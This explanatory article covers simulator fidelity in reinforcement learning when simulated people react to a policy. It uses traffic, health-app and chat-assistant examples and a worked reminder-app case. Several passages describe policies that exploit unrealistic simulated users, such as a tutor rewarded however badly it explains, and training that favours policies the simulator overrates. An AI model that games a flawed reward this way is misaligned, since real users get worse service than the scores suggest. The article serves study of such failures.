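# Simulator fidelity in reinforcement learning when people respond to the policy

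## What is a simulator in reinforcement learning, and how do people become part of it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Its uses include board games, robots, video recommendations, health apps and chat assistants. Much of the trial and error takes place in a simulator, which is any stand-in for the real environment, whether engineers wrote it by hand or fitted it to data. In several of these uses, the real environment is largely a person, who reacts to what the system does. People may get tired of the system, learn to predict it, or stop using it. Simulator fidelity here means how well the simulator reproduces those reactions.

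A phone app that decides each morning whether to remind its user to go for a walk can illustrate the basic terms. The app has two *actions*, send a reminder or stay silent. The *state* is the set of variables the app treats as sufficient to predict what happens next, such as the day of the week, whether the user walked yesterday, and how many reminders it sent in the past week. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on what the app observes, such as "send if the user did not walk yesterday". The *reward* is the day's score, which is 1 if the user walks and 0 otherwise. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible state tomorrow, given today's state and action.

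A state is sufficient if it and the current action hold all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. This requirement is usually called the Markov property, as in the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In principle, a designer can always satisfy it by putting the entire past into the state, as Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field. But that gets unwieldy, so the designer picks a handful of variables and hopes they are enough. If the user has grown sick of reminders and no variable tracks this, two mornings with the same recorded state can turn out quite differently.

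The *return* is the quantity the policy should maximise, namely the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 it is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *horizon* is how far ahead that sum reaches. The designer can fix it at a number of steps or let γ set a soft limit. Murphy gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor of 1 − 1/T amounts to looking about T steps ahead, so γ = 0.9 gives the reminder app a horizon of around ten days. At γ = 0 only today counts, so the app sends a reminder whenever doing so makes a walk today more likely, regardless of next week's irritation.

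A designer has to choose the horizon because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that must learn to avoid obstacles. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign. If the horizon is too long, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel, and other drivers respond badly to both behaviors.

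### Why training happens in simulators

Each user of the reminder app yields one decision a day, so collecting a million decisions from real users would take about 2,700 person-years. Reinforcement learning can need that much data. Murphy mentions that leading methods for Atari video games need millions of frames of play, and that OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data. Trials with people are much smaller. In the Oralytics trial, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided when to send people prompts about brushing their teeth. The trial had 72 participants for up to 70 days each, or at most 5,040 participant-days, according to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024).

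A policy in training has to try things that turn out badly, since that is how it learns. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, name expense as the obstacle to live learning in robotics, education and healthcare, and danger as the obstacle in driving and healthcare. A simulator removes both obstacles, and it also lets engineers run the same scenario twice or run thousands of copies at once. Simulated users can also be reset, whereas a real user whom a bad policy annoyed last month is no longer a fresh test subject.

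Developers of health apps now build simulators too. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes one that its developers fitted to data from an earlier trial of activity suggestions so they could compare candidate algorithms before the next trial.

Formally, a simulator replaces the real transition function, T_real, with an approximation, T_sim. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the return a policy earns in the simulator and the return it earns in deployment. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call this difference the performance gap, and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. A simulator can be wrong in many ways that don't affect the policy's performance, so fidelity matters in the aspects the policy depends on. Aljalbout and colleagues say that exact replication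 is not achievable, and not necessary if the policy is robust to the differences. Their survey cites drone-racing policies that were trained in simulation and went on to beat human champions.

### Model-free and model-based learning, and where the data come from

The standard names for the two main families of algorithm mislead newcomers a little. *Model-free* means only that the learning algorithm does not fit its own model of the transition function. Such an algorithm takes actions, observes the return that follows, and shifts the policy toward actions that led to high returns. It can do this inside a simulator, even though the simulator is itself a model.

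A *model-based* algorithm fits a *learned model* (also called a "world model") to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It adjusts the model until the model gives the recorded outcomes as high a probability as possible. Murphy describes two ways to use the model. The algorithm can search through possible futures before each action and take the first step of the best one, or it can generate imagined experience in bulk and train a policy on that, often with a model-free method.

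A learned model can help the policy learn more from each real interaction. But the policy may steer the model into states for which nobody has collected data. The model's predictions are unreliable there, so the policy learns the wrong behavior. The usual remedy is to run the policy in the real world, add the results to the data, refit the model, and repeat. For the reminder app, the choice between the two families partly determines where errors come from. They can come from the programmer's guesses about the user if a model-free learner trains in a hand-written simulator, or from gaps in the log if the learner is model-based.

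Those gaps depend on which rule generated the log. Data are *on-policy* if the policy under training generated them, and *off-policy* if another rule did, such as an older version of the app, a human operator or a coin toss. The extreme case is *offline* learning, where the developers have one fixed dataset and collect no more data until the policy is in use.

Off-policy data bring the problem of *distribution shift*, in which a new policy takes actions and reaches states that were rare or absent under the old one. Suppose the old version of the app sent reminders sparingly, so its log shows only how people respond to an occasional reminder. If a new policy sends one every morning, the learner will still estimate how people respond to the thirtieth in a row, even though nobody in the log received that many. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)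 gives the standard account, which is that value estimates become unreliable outside the dataset and the errors compound over time. Most offline methods respond with deliberate pessimism about actions that the data do not cover.

### When the environment is a person

Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole history of states and actions as a product. Unrolled, it looks like this:

p = d(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

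Here d gives the probability of each starting state, π is the policy and T is the transition function. The developer controls every π in that line. In the reminder app, T describes almost entirely how the user behaves: they read the message or swipe it away, walk or stay in, and wake up the next morning slightly more or less willing. The reward also comes from the user. A wrong model of the user therefore makes the simulated environment wrong, and a policy that is optimal there can do poorly with real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) states the same view for chat assistants.

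When Murphy explains why conversations with a chatbot vary in length, he treats the user's replies as randomness in the environment. This is formally correct, because T is a set of probabilities. But those probabilities depend on what the chatbot has just written, which is easy to miss when textbooks call the replies random.

The part of a simulator that produces a person's behaviour is the *user simulator*, today often a language model instructed to act as a customer, patient or student. In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (2025), Lin and Tomlin describe a language model that is asked to play a beginner in linear algebra but responds as if it understands any explanation at once. A tutor trained against this student earns its reward however badly it explains, so the training does not push it towards better explanations. Lin and Tomlin warn more generally that reinforcement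 learning pushes a policy to exploit every unrealistic feature of the simulated user. Training therefore tends to find the ways in which the simulated user is easier to please than a real person.

Much simpler simulators contain assumptions of the same kind, sometimes in a single constraint. The Oralytics developers built their models of participants so that a prompt could never make simulated brushing worse than no prompt, a result they considered nonsensical. That may well be fair for toothbrushing, but it means a policy trained in the simulator can't learn to avoid prompts that immediately make brushing worse.

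People are different from friction as a simulation problem because they can learn about the policy and respond to it. Roboticists have dealt with wrong transition functions for decades. Aljalbout and colleagues list contact and friction among the main sources of error, and they warn that a policy can score well in simulation simply by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. For example, a walking robot might learn a gait that needs more grip than the real floor provides, and slip. The engineers can then measure the floor's friction, correct the simulator and train again. The correction stays accurate because the floor's friction is the same for the new gait as for the old one.

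Drivers, however, learn from how automated cars behave. If they find that the cars always give way, some may start to cut in. The policy would then have changed how people merge, making the engineers' earlier measurements out of date.

This contrast isn't absolute, because a robot's actions also change its later dynamics. The same survey includes robot joints that wear with use and battery voltage that drops under load. A designer who could put everything a driver remembers and expects into the state could also model the driver as a fixed transition function, as with a floor. But that state is harder to obtain for a driver than for a joint. Wear depends on how hard and how long a joint has worked, which engineers can log, while a driver's next move depends partly on what the driver believes the car will do, which no sensor on the car can measure. Robot simulators mostly leave such beliefs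 out. Aljalbout and colleagues report that they typically reduce people to simplified agents with predefined motion patterns and basic reactions.

### Three time scales of human response

*Human response* means any change in people's behaviour or inner state that the policy's actions cause. These changes happen at very different speeds, and a simulator may capture only the fast ones.

**Within an interaction**, people respond in seconds or minutes. For example, another driver brakes to let a car in, a student asks a follow-up question, or a user rewords a request the assistant misread. These responses are the easiest to record because the action and the reaction appear next to each other in the same log.

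**Over repeated use**, people's response to the policy builds up across days or months. *StepCountJITAI* (2024), a simulator for apps that encourage walking, has a variable for habituation, the process by which people stop noticing or caring about a repeated message. It rises with each message and falls when none is sent. The reward is the number of steps above the person's baseline, scaled down by habituation, so a policy that constantly sends messages lowers its own reward. A second variable tracks the risk that the person will give up on the app. In the simulator from *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), the user's responsiveness drops by a set factor once the prompts meet a criterion for "too many", and recovers after about a week if the algorithm eases off. In both cases the designers wrote the rule themselves and left its strength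 as a setting. This is much better than leaving habituation out, but it is not a measurement of how people habituate.

Measuring it is hard because the relevant state is inside the person. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, points out that a missing response may itself be a sign of disengagement, though an analyst might treat it as a neutral gap in the data. The physical-activity simulator fitted to an earlier trial accounts for this with a hidden variable for how useful the person finds the app. It links that variable to behavior the researchers can observe, namely whether people open the app unprompted, wear their Fitbit and complete the daily check-in.

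**Across a population**, the response comes after deployment and can involve people who never used the system. Gilbert and colleagues call this exo-feedback, meaning that the domain itself shifts in response to the deployed policy. Smart thermostats may change what people consider a comfortable home, and so change a whole region's electrical load. A video recommender may give creators a reason to make attention-grabbing videos, including ones that use outrage or conspiracy, which would change the videos available to recommend. Theorists call an environment *performative*, or *policy-dependent*, when its transitions or rewards depend on the deployed policy. A simulator with a single user leaves out the creators, and developers could not have modeled their response from earlier logs because the creators had not yet seen what the new recommender would reward.

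## Which modelling choices leave human responses out?

Designers usually leave out human responses to a policy as a side effect of simplifying the simulator for a sensible reason, such as saving data or computing time. Seven such simplifications are common in simulators of traffic, health apps and recommendation.

These modelling choices cause errors in different places, which are easier to tell apart using the three kinds of feedback that Gilbert and colleagues distinguish. In *control feedback*, a policy observes its environment, acts and observes again, while its rule stays the same. An ordinary thermostat uses control feedback to turn on the furnace in a cold room. In *behavioural feedback*, the algorithm changes the policy by trial and error, based on past rewards. A smart thermostat uses it to learn how quickly to turn the furnace on. "Behavioural" here refers to the algorithm's behaviour,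 not the user's. In *exogenous feedback*, which the previous section called exo-feedback, the domain itself shifts after deployment.

### Log replay

In log replay, recorded people repeat what they did, whatever the policy does. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy this way, with the policy steering one car while all the others follow their recorded paths. If the policy brakes where the original driver didn't, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and may hit it. If the policy pushes into a gap, the recorded driver neither gives way nor speeds up to close it. Replay can therefore be too harsh or too lenient, depending on the manoeuvre.

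Replay is attractive because nobody has to write a model of a driver. The recorded behaviour came from real people, and it remains reasonably realistic as long as the policy drives roughly as the original driver did. Canevaro and colleagues also use replay because their reward measures how closely the car keeps to the original driver's position and speed, and the original path might no longer be sensible to follow if the other cars could react. They therefore end the episode, with a penalty, when the car leaves the road, overlaps another vehicle or strays too far from the recorded path. This keeps training where replay is roughly valid, but the policy gets little practice with situations that its own unusual driving would create.

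The benchmark nuPlan, built on more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities, lets researchers test the same planner with replayed traffic or with traffic that reacts according to a simple rule. On one of its test sets, the planner PLUTO (run without its refinement step) scores 88.89 with replay and 78.11 with reactive traffic. The other four planners that Canevaro and colleagues compare also lose points, but their own policy loses the least, falling from 90.38 to 86.51, even though they trained it entirely on replay. Training on replay therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a policy. They hypothesize that planners trained only to imitate recordings learn correlations between the movements of neighbouring traffic and the right action, and that these correlations no longer hold once the traffic reacts. A policy that learns by trial and error may rely on them less.

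*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) directly compares training with reactive traffic and training with replayed traffic. In the first second of six-second test runs, training with reactive traffic reduced collisions by more than 23% relative to training with replay. Its overall advantage shrank when the car replanned every half second, and an even mix of reactive and replayed traffic gave the most robust results.

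In log replay, the policy controls its own car, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. Current work tries to add other drivers' responses with learned models. *ReactDrive* (2026), for example, describes a driving world model that generates video in which surrounding vehicles respond when the controlled car departs from the recording. Such a model is hard to check because researchers can compare the generated traffic with the recording only for the car's original action. There is no record of how other drivers would have responded to a changed action, so the evaluation relies on estimated collision rates and the preferences of human viewers.

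### A fixed rule for how people react

A designer can simulate people with a rule instead of replaying their recorded behaviour. The usual choice in traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed, and the distance and speed of the car ahead. It takes little computation and reproduces stop-and-go waves, where cars on a crowded road brake and accelerate in turn for no visible reason.

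Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) use both methods in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a cruise controller that would smooth out such waves and save fuel on the I-24 highway near Nashville. Their training simulator has a single lane, with a replayed car in front, then the controlled car, then 24 IDM cars. Replaying the leader is fairly harmless because drivers mostly react to the car in front of them, not the one behind. The IDM cars do react to what happens ahead of them. But the simulator leaves out drivers in the next lane, who may move into the larger gaps that the controller leaves to smooth traffic.

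Lichtlé and colleagues added these lane changes for evaluation only, and made the chance of a cut-in depend on the size of the gap and the speed of the leading car. With 4% of the cars under control, the improvement in fuel economy shrank on four of the six test recordings and grew on the other two. On one of the four, it fell from 17.05% to 8.37%. Leaving out a human response can evidently make a policy look either better or worse than it is, and finding out which requires a simulator that includes the response or a road test like that of the CIRCLES project.

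The IDM also works poorly at junctions, because each car responds only to the vehicle ahead of it. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a model learned from driving data and reran the same planners. On the harder of the two test sets, the score of PDM-Closed, a planner that itself uses the IDM, fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while that of PlanTF, which imitates human driving, rose from 60.34 to 73.41. If the learned traffic is more realistic, the IDM simulation had ranked these two planners in the wrong order.

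Learned traffic seems to give a fairer test than IDM traffic. When Peng and colleagues made the controlled car repeat what the human driver had done, it scored only 68.80 among IDM cars and 85.85 among the learned ones, and real human driving is unlikely to deserve the lower score. But learned traffic may still favour planners that drive like the recording, because it is learned from the same kind of recordings as the imitating planners, and because only the cars that interact most with the controlled car are reactive, while the rest replay the log.

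A fixed rule keeps control feedback in the simulator but limits it to reactions the designer thought of. This is also true of the hand-written rules in *StepCountJITAI*, which *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) still builds on.

### A state without fatigue, trust or preferences

A model can also omit a human reaction because its state lacks the variable that drives it. Gilbert and colleagues call selecting states and actions "pruning information" and connect it with control feedback. Their example is a self-driving car near a crossing. The car could track pedestrians' eye movements to predict who is about to step out, or keep a standard distance from everyone. The second option is cruder but far easier to train. Fatigue, trust and preferences are likely candidates for pruning, since no sensor measures them and each extra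 variable requires more data.

Intentions are just as hard to observe. Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control*, point out that a larger gap on a congested highway helps if drivers from a slower lane merge into it, and wastes road space if they don't. A controller can't see which they intend to do. The paper's solution is to control the density of traffic near a bottleneck, which doesn't require guessing what any particular driver will do. This is a sensible way to handle an incomplete state, though it works only where the goal depends on aggregate behaviour.

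When the missing variable matters to the individual decision, the Markov property fails. The reminder app example from the previous section shows the consequences with little arithmetic.

Suppose the user is either fresh or tired. A reminder succeeds if it produces a walk the user would not otherwise have taken, which happens with probability 0.5 when the user is fresh and 0.1 when they are tired. Any reminder leaves the user tired the next day, and one day without a reminder makes them fresh again. Each success adds 1 to the reward, and each reminder subtracts 0.15 for the annoyance.

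The old version of the app sent reminders at random on 20% of days, so 1,000 days of its log contain about 200 reminders. About 160 of them reached a fresh user, and 80 of those succeeded. The other 40 came the day after another reminder and reached a tired user, so only 4 succeeded. In total, 84 of the 200 reminders succeeded, or 0.42 per reminder.

A designer builds a simulator from this log without a variable for tiredness. In the simulator, every reminder succeeds with probability 0.42 and earns 0.42 − 0.15 = 0.27 on average, whatever happened the day before. The best policy there is to send a reminder every day, for a predicted reward of 0.27 a day. But a real user who gets daily reminders is tired from the second day on, so the long-run reward is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 a day. This is worse than sending nothing, and worse than the old policy, which earned 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054 a day. Reminding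 only fresh users means sending a reminder every other day, which earns (0.5 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.175 a day.

The failure of the Markov property is visible in the log:

P(success | reminder) = 0.42

P(success | reminder today, none yesterday) = 0.5

P(success | reminder today and yesterday) = 0.1

If the state were sufficient, yesterday's reminder would make no difference to the prediction. Here it changes the probability by a factor of five.

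The error is easy to miss because the simulator predicts the old policy's reward exactly. If the app sends reminders at random on a fraction p of days, the user is tired on a fraction p of days, and the real reward is p × (0.35 − 0.4p). The simulator predicts 0.27p. The two agree at p = 0.2, the reminder rate when the data was collected, and the gap between them widens as p rises above that.

| Policy | Predicted reward per day | Real reward per day |
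|---|---|---|
| At random on 20% of days (old policy) | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| At random on 44% of days | 0.119 | 0.077 |
| Every other day (only fresh users) | 0.135 | 0.175 |
| Every day | 0.270 | −0.050 |

A designer who tested the simulator by running the old policy in it would find no fault. Yet it ranks the worst of these four policies first. (Refitting it after the new policy goes live changes the picture, which is a matter for a later section.)

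In this example the remedy is cheap. The log already records whether the app sent a reminder yesterday, and adding that one variable to the state restores the Markov property. Real fatigue probably has a longer memory. In the simulator that Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, built and that *StepCountJITAI* extends, habituation h runs from 0 to 1 and changes at each step like this:

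h → 0.9 × h, if the app sends no message

h → h + 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, if it sends one

A well-chosen message then adds 200 × (1 − h) steps to the user's walking. After twenty messages in a row, h reaches 1 and messages add nothing. If the app sends one at every other opportunity, h settles at 0.5 after each message, and each message adds 100 steps. Knowing only that the user got a message yesterday isn't enough to predict the effect of the next one, because h could be 0.05 or 1.

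Karine and colleagues also tested what happens when the simulator includes habituation and the risk of disengagement but the learning algorithm can't observe either. The policies learned by a value-function method, which estimates how much each action is worth in each state, got drastically worse. Those learned by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly according to the returns of whole episodes, declined much less. The number of simulated users was not limited, so the result shows what is possible in principle.

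Hiding a response from the learner is different from leaving it out of the simulator. In the reminder example, a learner that can't see tiredness but trains on users who do get tired could still discover that random reminders on about 44% of days beat daily ones. If the simulated users never get tired, no algorithm trained on them can discover this.

A designer who wants to add fatigue to a simulator needs to know what it depends on. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City responded to more than a million on-screen reminders about recommended care. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated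 an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not show the decline over months that would be expected if people simply wore out with exposure. These data are observational, and clinicians who get more reminders may differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a count of days since launch would be the wrong fatigue variable for this group and that a count of reminders per visit might be a better one. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline with time, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

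### A short horizon

Even if a simulator models a person's reaction realistically, the learner ignores it if it comes after the period the reward covers. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The algorithm aimed to send reminders when the participant was likely to open the app within the next 30 minutes. Whether a reminder makes the person less responsive the next week falls outside that window. According to Karine and colleagues, most earlier work on reinforcement learning for such apps used *contextual bandits*, algorithms that choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

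Their own simulator shows how this can go wrong. Each message can suit one of two situations, such as stressed or not stressed, and the app has to guess which one applies. A correct guess adds up to 200 steps that day, a general-purpose message adds up to 50, and a wrong guess adds none, which is no worse than sending no message. Since the more likely situation has at least a 50% chance of being the right one, guessing it adds at least 100 steps on average, and an algorithm that looks only at today's steps will guess every time. But each wrong guess also adds 0.4 to the risk of disengagement, and the user quits when that risk reaches 1, so three wrong guesses in close succession are enough to lose the user.

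The main reason to accept a short horizon is that it requires less data. With a 30-minute window, each reminder can be evaluated on its own after half an hour, whereas an effect on next month's motivation takes a month to observe and is hard to attribute to any one reminder. In the experiments with *StepCountJITAI*, methods that plan ahead reached an average return of about 3,000, compared with about 1,500 for a bandit method. But they had 1,500 simulated participants per run to learn from, far more than most trials of this kind can recruit.

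The horizon and the state can also compensate for each other. In the reminder example, an app whose state includes whether the user is tired doesn't need to plan ahead, because reminding a tired user immediately loses 0.05. If the penalty for a reminder were only 0.05 instead of 0.15, reminding a tired user would yield 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 today, and a short-sighted app would do it every day. An app that looked one day further ahead would wait, since reminding a fresh user tomorrow would yield 0.45.

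Gilbert and colleagues link the choice of horizon to all three kinds of feedback. It affects behavioural feedback most directly, because people react to the policy but the algorithm evaluates it as if they hadn't.

### One average person

Many simulators give every user the same response probabilities, usually because no single person's log is long enough to estimate individual ones. This replaces each person's part in the control loop with an average reaction that may not match anyone's.

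In the *HabitWalk* trial, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) followed 24 participants through 105 days of randomised app prompts to take a brisk 15-minute walk. The walking habit grew very differently from person to person.

A simulator that models only the average user can lead to a suboptimal policy even if all its predictions are correct. Suppose half the reminder app's users tire as before and the other half never tire, so they always respond to a reminder with probability 0.5. The average user then responds with probability 0.5 when rested and 0.3 the day after a reminder. For this average user, daily reminders would earn 0.15 a day and reminders every other day 0.175, so the app reminds everyone every other day. It earns exactly the predicted 0.175. Reminding the tireless half daily would have earned 0.35 from them and raised the overall average to about 0.26, but nothing in the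 deployed policy's results would reveal this.

*StepCountJITAI* varies its simulated participants by drawing new rates of habituation and recovery for each one, up to 25% above or below the default in the main experiment. Some participants therefore tire of reminders faster than others, but none likes being reminded or forms a habit strong enough to make the reminders unnecessary.

### Users who never affect one another

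Giving each simulated user a separate copy of the environment leaves out the effects users have on each other. This is convenient because the copies can run in parallel and the designer needs to model only one person. In an app that reminds people to walk, users probably have little effect on each other, apart from friends who walk together. On a social network, one user's click changes what others see. Gilbert and colleagues note that network effects make popular posts more popular, because the platform recommends them to more and more people. A simulator with isolated users can't reproduce these surges in popularity.

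The same problem arises when many copies of a policy share a road or a market. Lichtlé and colleagues trained one controlled car at a time, then tested eight or twenty of them in a line of 200 vehicles. They suggest training several together as a next step. Gilbert and colleagues mention the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value. The crash involved programs more than people, but a simulator that tested each program against a fixed market would have missed it because it would have left out the other programs' reactions. Gilbert and colleagues connect multi-agent training with exogenous feedback. When one user's action affects another within seconds, as on a road, the missing response is also part of the control loop.

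### A transition function that never changes

The last simplification is to treat the transition function as fixed over time. Standard reinforcement learning assumes this, and a log from one period gives the designer little basis for modelling anything else. The simulator then leaves out any change in how people respond after they have lived with the policy for a while. Such a change is the plainest form of exogenous feedback.

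In the simulated highway of Veksler and colleagues, human drivers follow the IDM with fixed parameters. The researchers tuned how assertively drivers change lanes until the congestion looked plausible. Overly aggressive settings jammed the whole road, while overly timid ones made it behave like a single lane. The controller then tells equipped cars to leave more space near a merge, but the simulated drivers stay equally assertive however many of these gaps they encounter. Nobody has data on how many real drivers would learn to push in, because the gaps haven't been there before.

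How much experience people have had with the policy is, in principle, another missing state variable. Ordinary fatigue varies within the log, so an analyst who looked could have found the 40 reminders that the old reminder app sent to tired users by chance. But a log from before deployment contains no drivers who are used to the new controller, so their behaviour cannot be recovered from it.

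## How does a small error about people grow into a bad policy?

When a simulator leaves out a human response, it gives some of people's reactions the wrong probability. Even small errors can add up over a long interaction, because a wrong reaction early on changes what follows. The *simulation lemma*, the standard result on this problem, limits how far a policy's return in the simulator can be from its return with real people. But the lemma applies to one fixed policy, whereas training searches through many policies and favours those whose returns are higher in the simulator than with real people.

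### The simulation lemma

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the lemma for chat assistants. An assistant with policy π talks with a user for H turns, numbered from 0 to H − 1. Its expected return is J_real(π) with real users and J_sim(π) with simulated ones. Each turn's reward lies between −R_max and R_max.

The lemma also uses a measure of the simulated user's error. For any conversation so far, take the absolute difference between the real and simulated probability of each possible reply, and add up these differences. The one-step error δᵢ is the average of this sum over the conversations that the assistant reaches by turn i with real users. Suppose users can only accept or reject a suggested edit, and real users accept it 50% of the time while simulated users accept it 52.5% of the time. The error is then 0.025 + 0.025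 = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2.

The lemma is:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) × δᵢ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, H − 1

If the error is 0.05 at every turn, the bound is 2.75 × R_max for a 10-turn conversation (0.05 × 55) and 10.5 × R_max for a 20-turn conversation (0.05 × 210), which is nearly four times as large.

To see why, imagine the same assistant talking with real and simulated users side by side. Let Δₜ be the difference between the two sets of conversations at turn t, measured in the same way as δ but over whole conversations. Both sets start identically, so Δ₀ = 0. At each turn, the simulated user may react differently from a real user to the same conversation, which adds at most δₜ. Any earlier difference carries over, but it can't grow by itself: if the same assistant and the same simulated user continue two sets of conversations, the sets can become more alike but not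 less. Therefore

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + δₜ

With an error of 0.05 per turn, the conversations differ by at most 0.05 after the first reply, 0.10 after the second and 0.15 after the third. A turn's reward can depend on the user's reply, so the error in its expected reward is at most that turn's figure times R_max. Over three turns, the total is at most 0.30 × R_max. The factor H − i appears because the first error can affect all three rewards, while the last can affect only one.

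Errors can grow almost this fast. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a two-state example that can be adapted to people. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for every turn in which the user is still there. The simulated user never leaves, but real users quit with probability 0.025 after each turn and don't come back. This is again a one-step error of 0.05. The simulator predicts a return of 10 for 10 turns and 20 for 20 turns, whereas the real returns are about 8.95 and 15.89. Doubling the number of turns therefore increases the gap nearly fourfold, from 1.05 to 4.11.

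Lobel and Parr prove that this one-step error can't produce a larger gap if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets them right. They also show that the usual bound becomes far too large over long horizons, because it keeps adding misplaced probability at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. For 100 turns with such rewards, the usual formula allows a gap of about 124, although no conversation can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr's formula gives about 63.

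### Training on fixed conversation logs

A developer can avoid simulated users by training the assistant on recorded conversations. The assistant then practises writing the next reply in a conversation that another policy produced, and nobody responds to what it writes. This is the conversational equivalent of log replay.

Wang and colleagues prove a companion result for this case. Let π_data be the policy that produced the log, and let εᵢ be the difference between the two policies' action probabilities at turn i, averaged over the histories that π_data reaches. Then

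|J(π) − J(π_data)| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) × εᵢ

Both returns now come from conversations with real users. The derivation is the same, except that the conversations diverge because the assistant, rather than the user, writes something different. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small mistake on its first turn. A real student would object or get confused, but the log contains only expert tutoring, so the tutor has never practised recovering from a mistake and may well make more.

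They take the theorem to show that errors compound quadratically when an assistant trains on logs. But the theorem only limits how much the two returns can differ, so the new policy could also be much better than the old one. Their practical point still holds, since the log doesn't show how students would have reacted to the new tutor. Training with a simulated user lets the assistant practise on its own mistakes, but it brings back the simulator's error δ.

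### Why low error on logged data is not enough

In the lemma, δ is the error along the path that the evaluated policy takes with real people. Before deployment, a developer usually has data only from an older policy, and the error on that data can be very different from δ.

This happens in the reminder app from the previous section. Its simulator used a success probability of 0.42 for every reminder, when the true probability was 0.5 for fresh users and 0.1 for tired ones. The one-step error is 0.16 when a reminder reaches a fresh user, 0.64 when it reaches a tired user, and 0 on days without a reminder. The old app reminded a fresh user on 16% of days and a tired user on 4%, so its average error was 0.16 × 0.16 + 0.04 × 0.64 ≈ 0.051. Under the daily reminders chosen using the simulator, the user is tired from the second day on, and the error is 0.64 a day, more than twelve times as high.

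Suppose the designer puts the log's error of 0.051 into the lemma to check the daily policy over ten days. No reward in this example is larger than 0.85, so the bound is 0.85 × 55 × 0.051 ≈ 2.4. The simulator predicts a return of 2.7. A real user who starts fresh brings in 0.35 on the first day and −0.05 on each of the other nine, totaling −0.10. The gap is 2.8, which is larger than the calculated bound.

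The lemma still holds here, but the designer applied it with the error of a different policy. With the daily policy's own errors, the bound would be about 26, which is correct but useless because no two ten-day returns in this example can differ by more than 10.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that starts from the error on logged data and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. This term is large for an app that goes from sending reminders on 20% of days to sending them every day. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) similarly guarantees good performance only relative to policies whose states and actions are close to those in the exploration data.

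The original lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), avoids this problem by requiring every transition probability and expected reward in the model to be close to the real one, for every state and action. With discounted rewards, every policy's return in the model is then close to its real return, even if the policy was optimised in the model.

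Kearns and Singh used the lemma to decide how often a learning program must try each action in a state before it can treat the state as "known". Their program plans in a model that combines all unknown states into one with no reward, so errors about those states can't make a policy look good. It then either follows a policy that does well within the known states or explores an unknown one. In their formula, halving the permitted error in the return requires sixteen times as many visits to each state. This approach is hard to use with people, because the app would have to send thirty reminders in a row to a great many users to learn how they respond to the thirtieth.

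### Training favours policies that the simulator overrates

For any policy, the simulated return is the real return plus the simulator's error for that policy:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + error(π)

Training favors policies with a high J_sim, which can result from a large positive error as well as from good performance. Suppose 100 policies would all earn 10 with real people, and the simulator's predictions scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The simulator is right on average, but the highest of the 100 predictions will typically be about 12.5. If the policies also differ in real quality, the one with the highest prediction may be a poor policy with a large positive error. In the reminder app, the simulator overestimated daily reminders by 0.32 a day and underestimated reminders every other day by 0.04, so it ranked the worst policy first.

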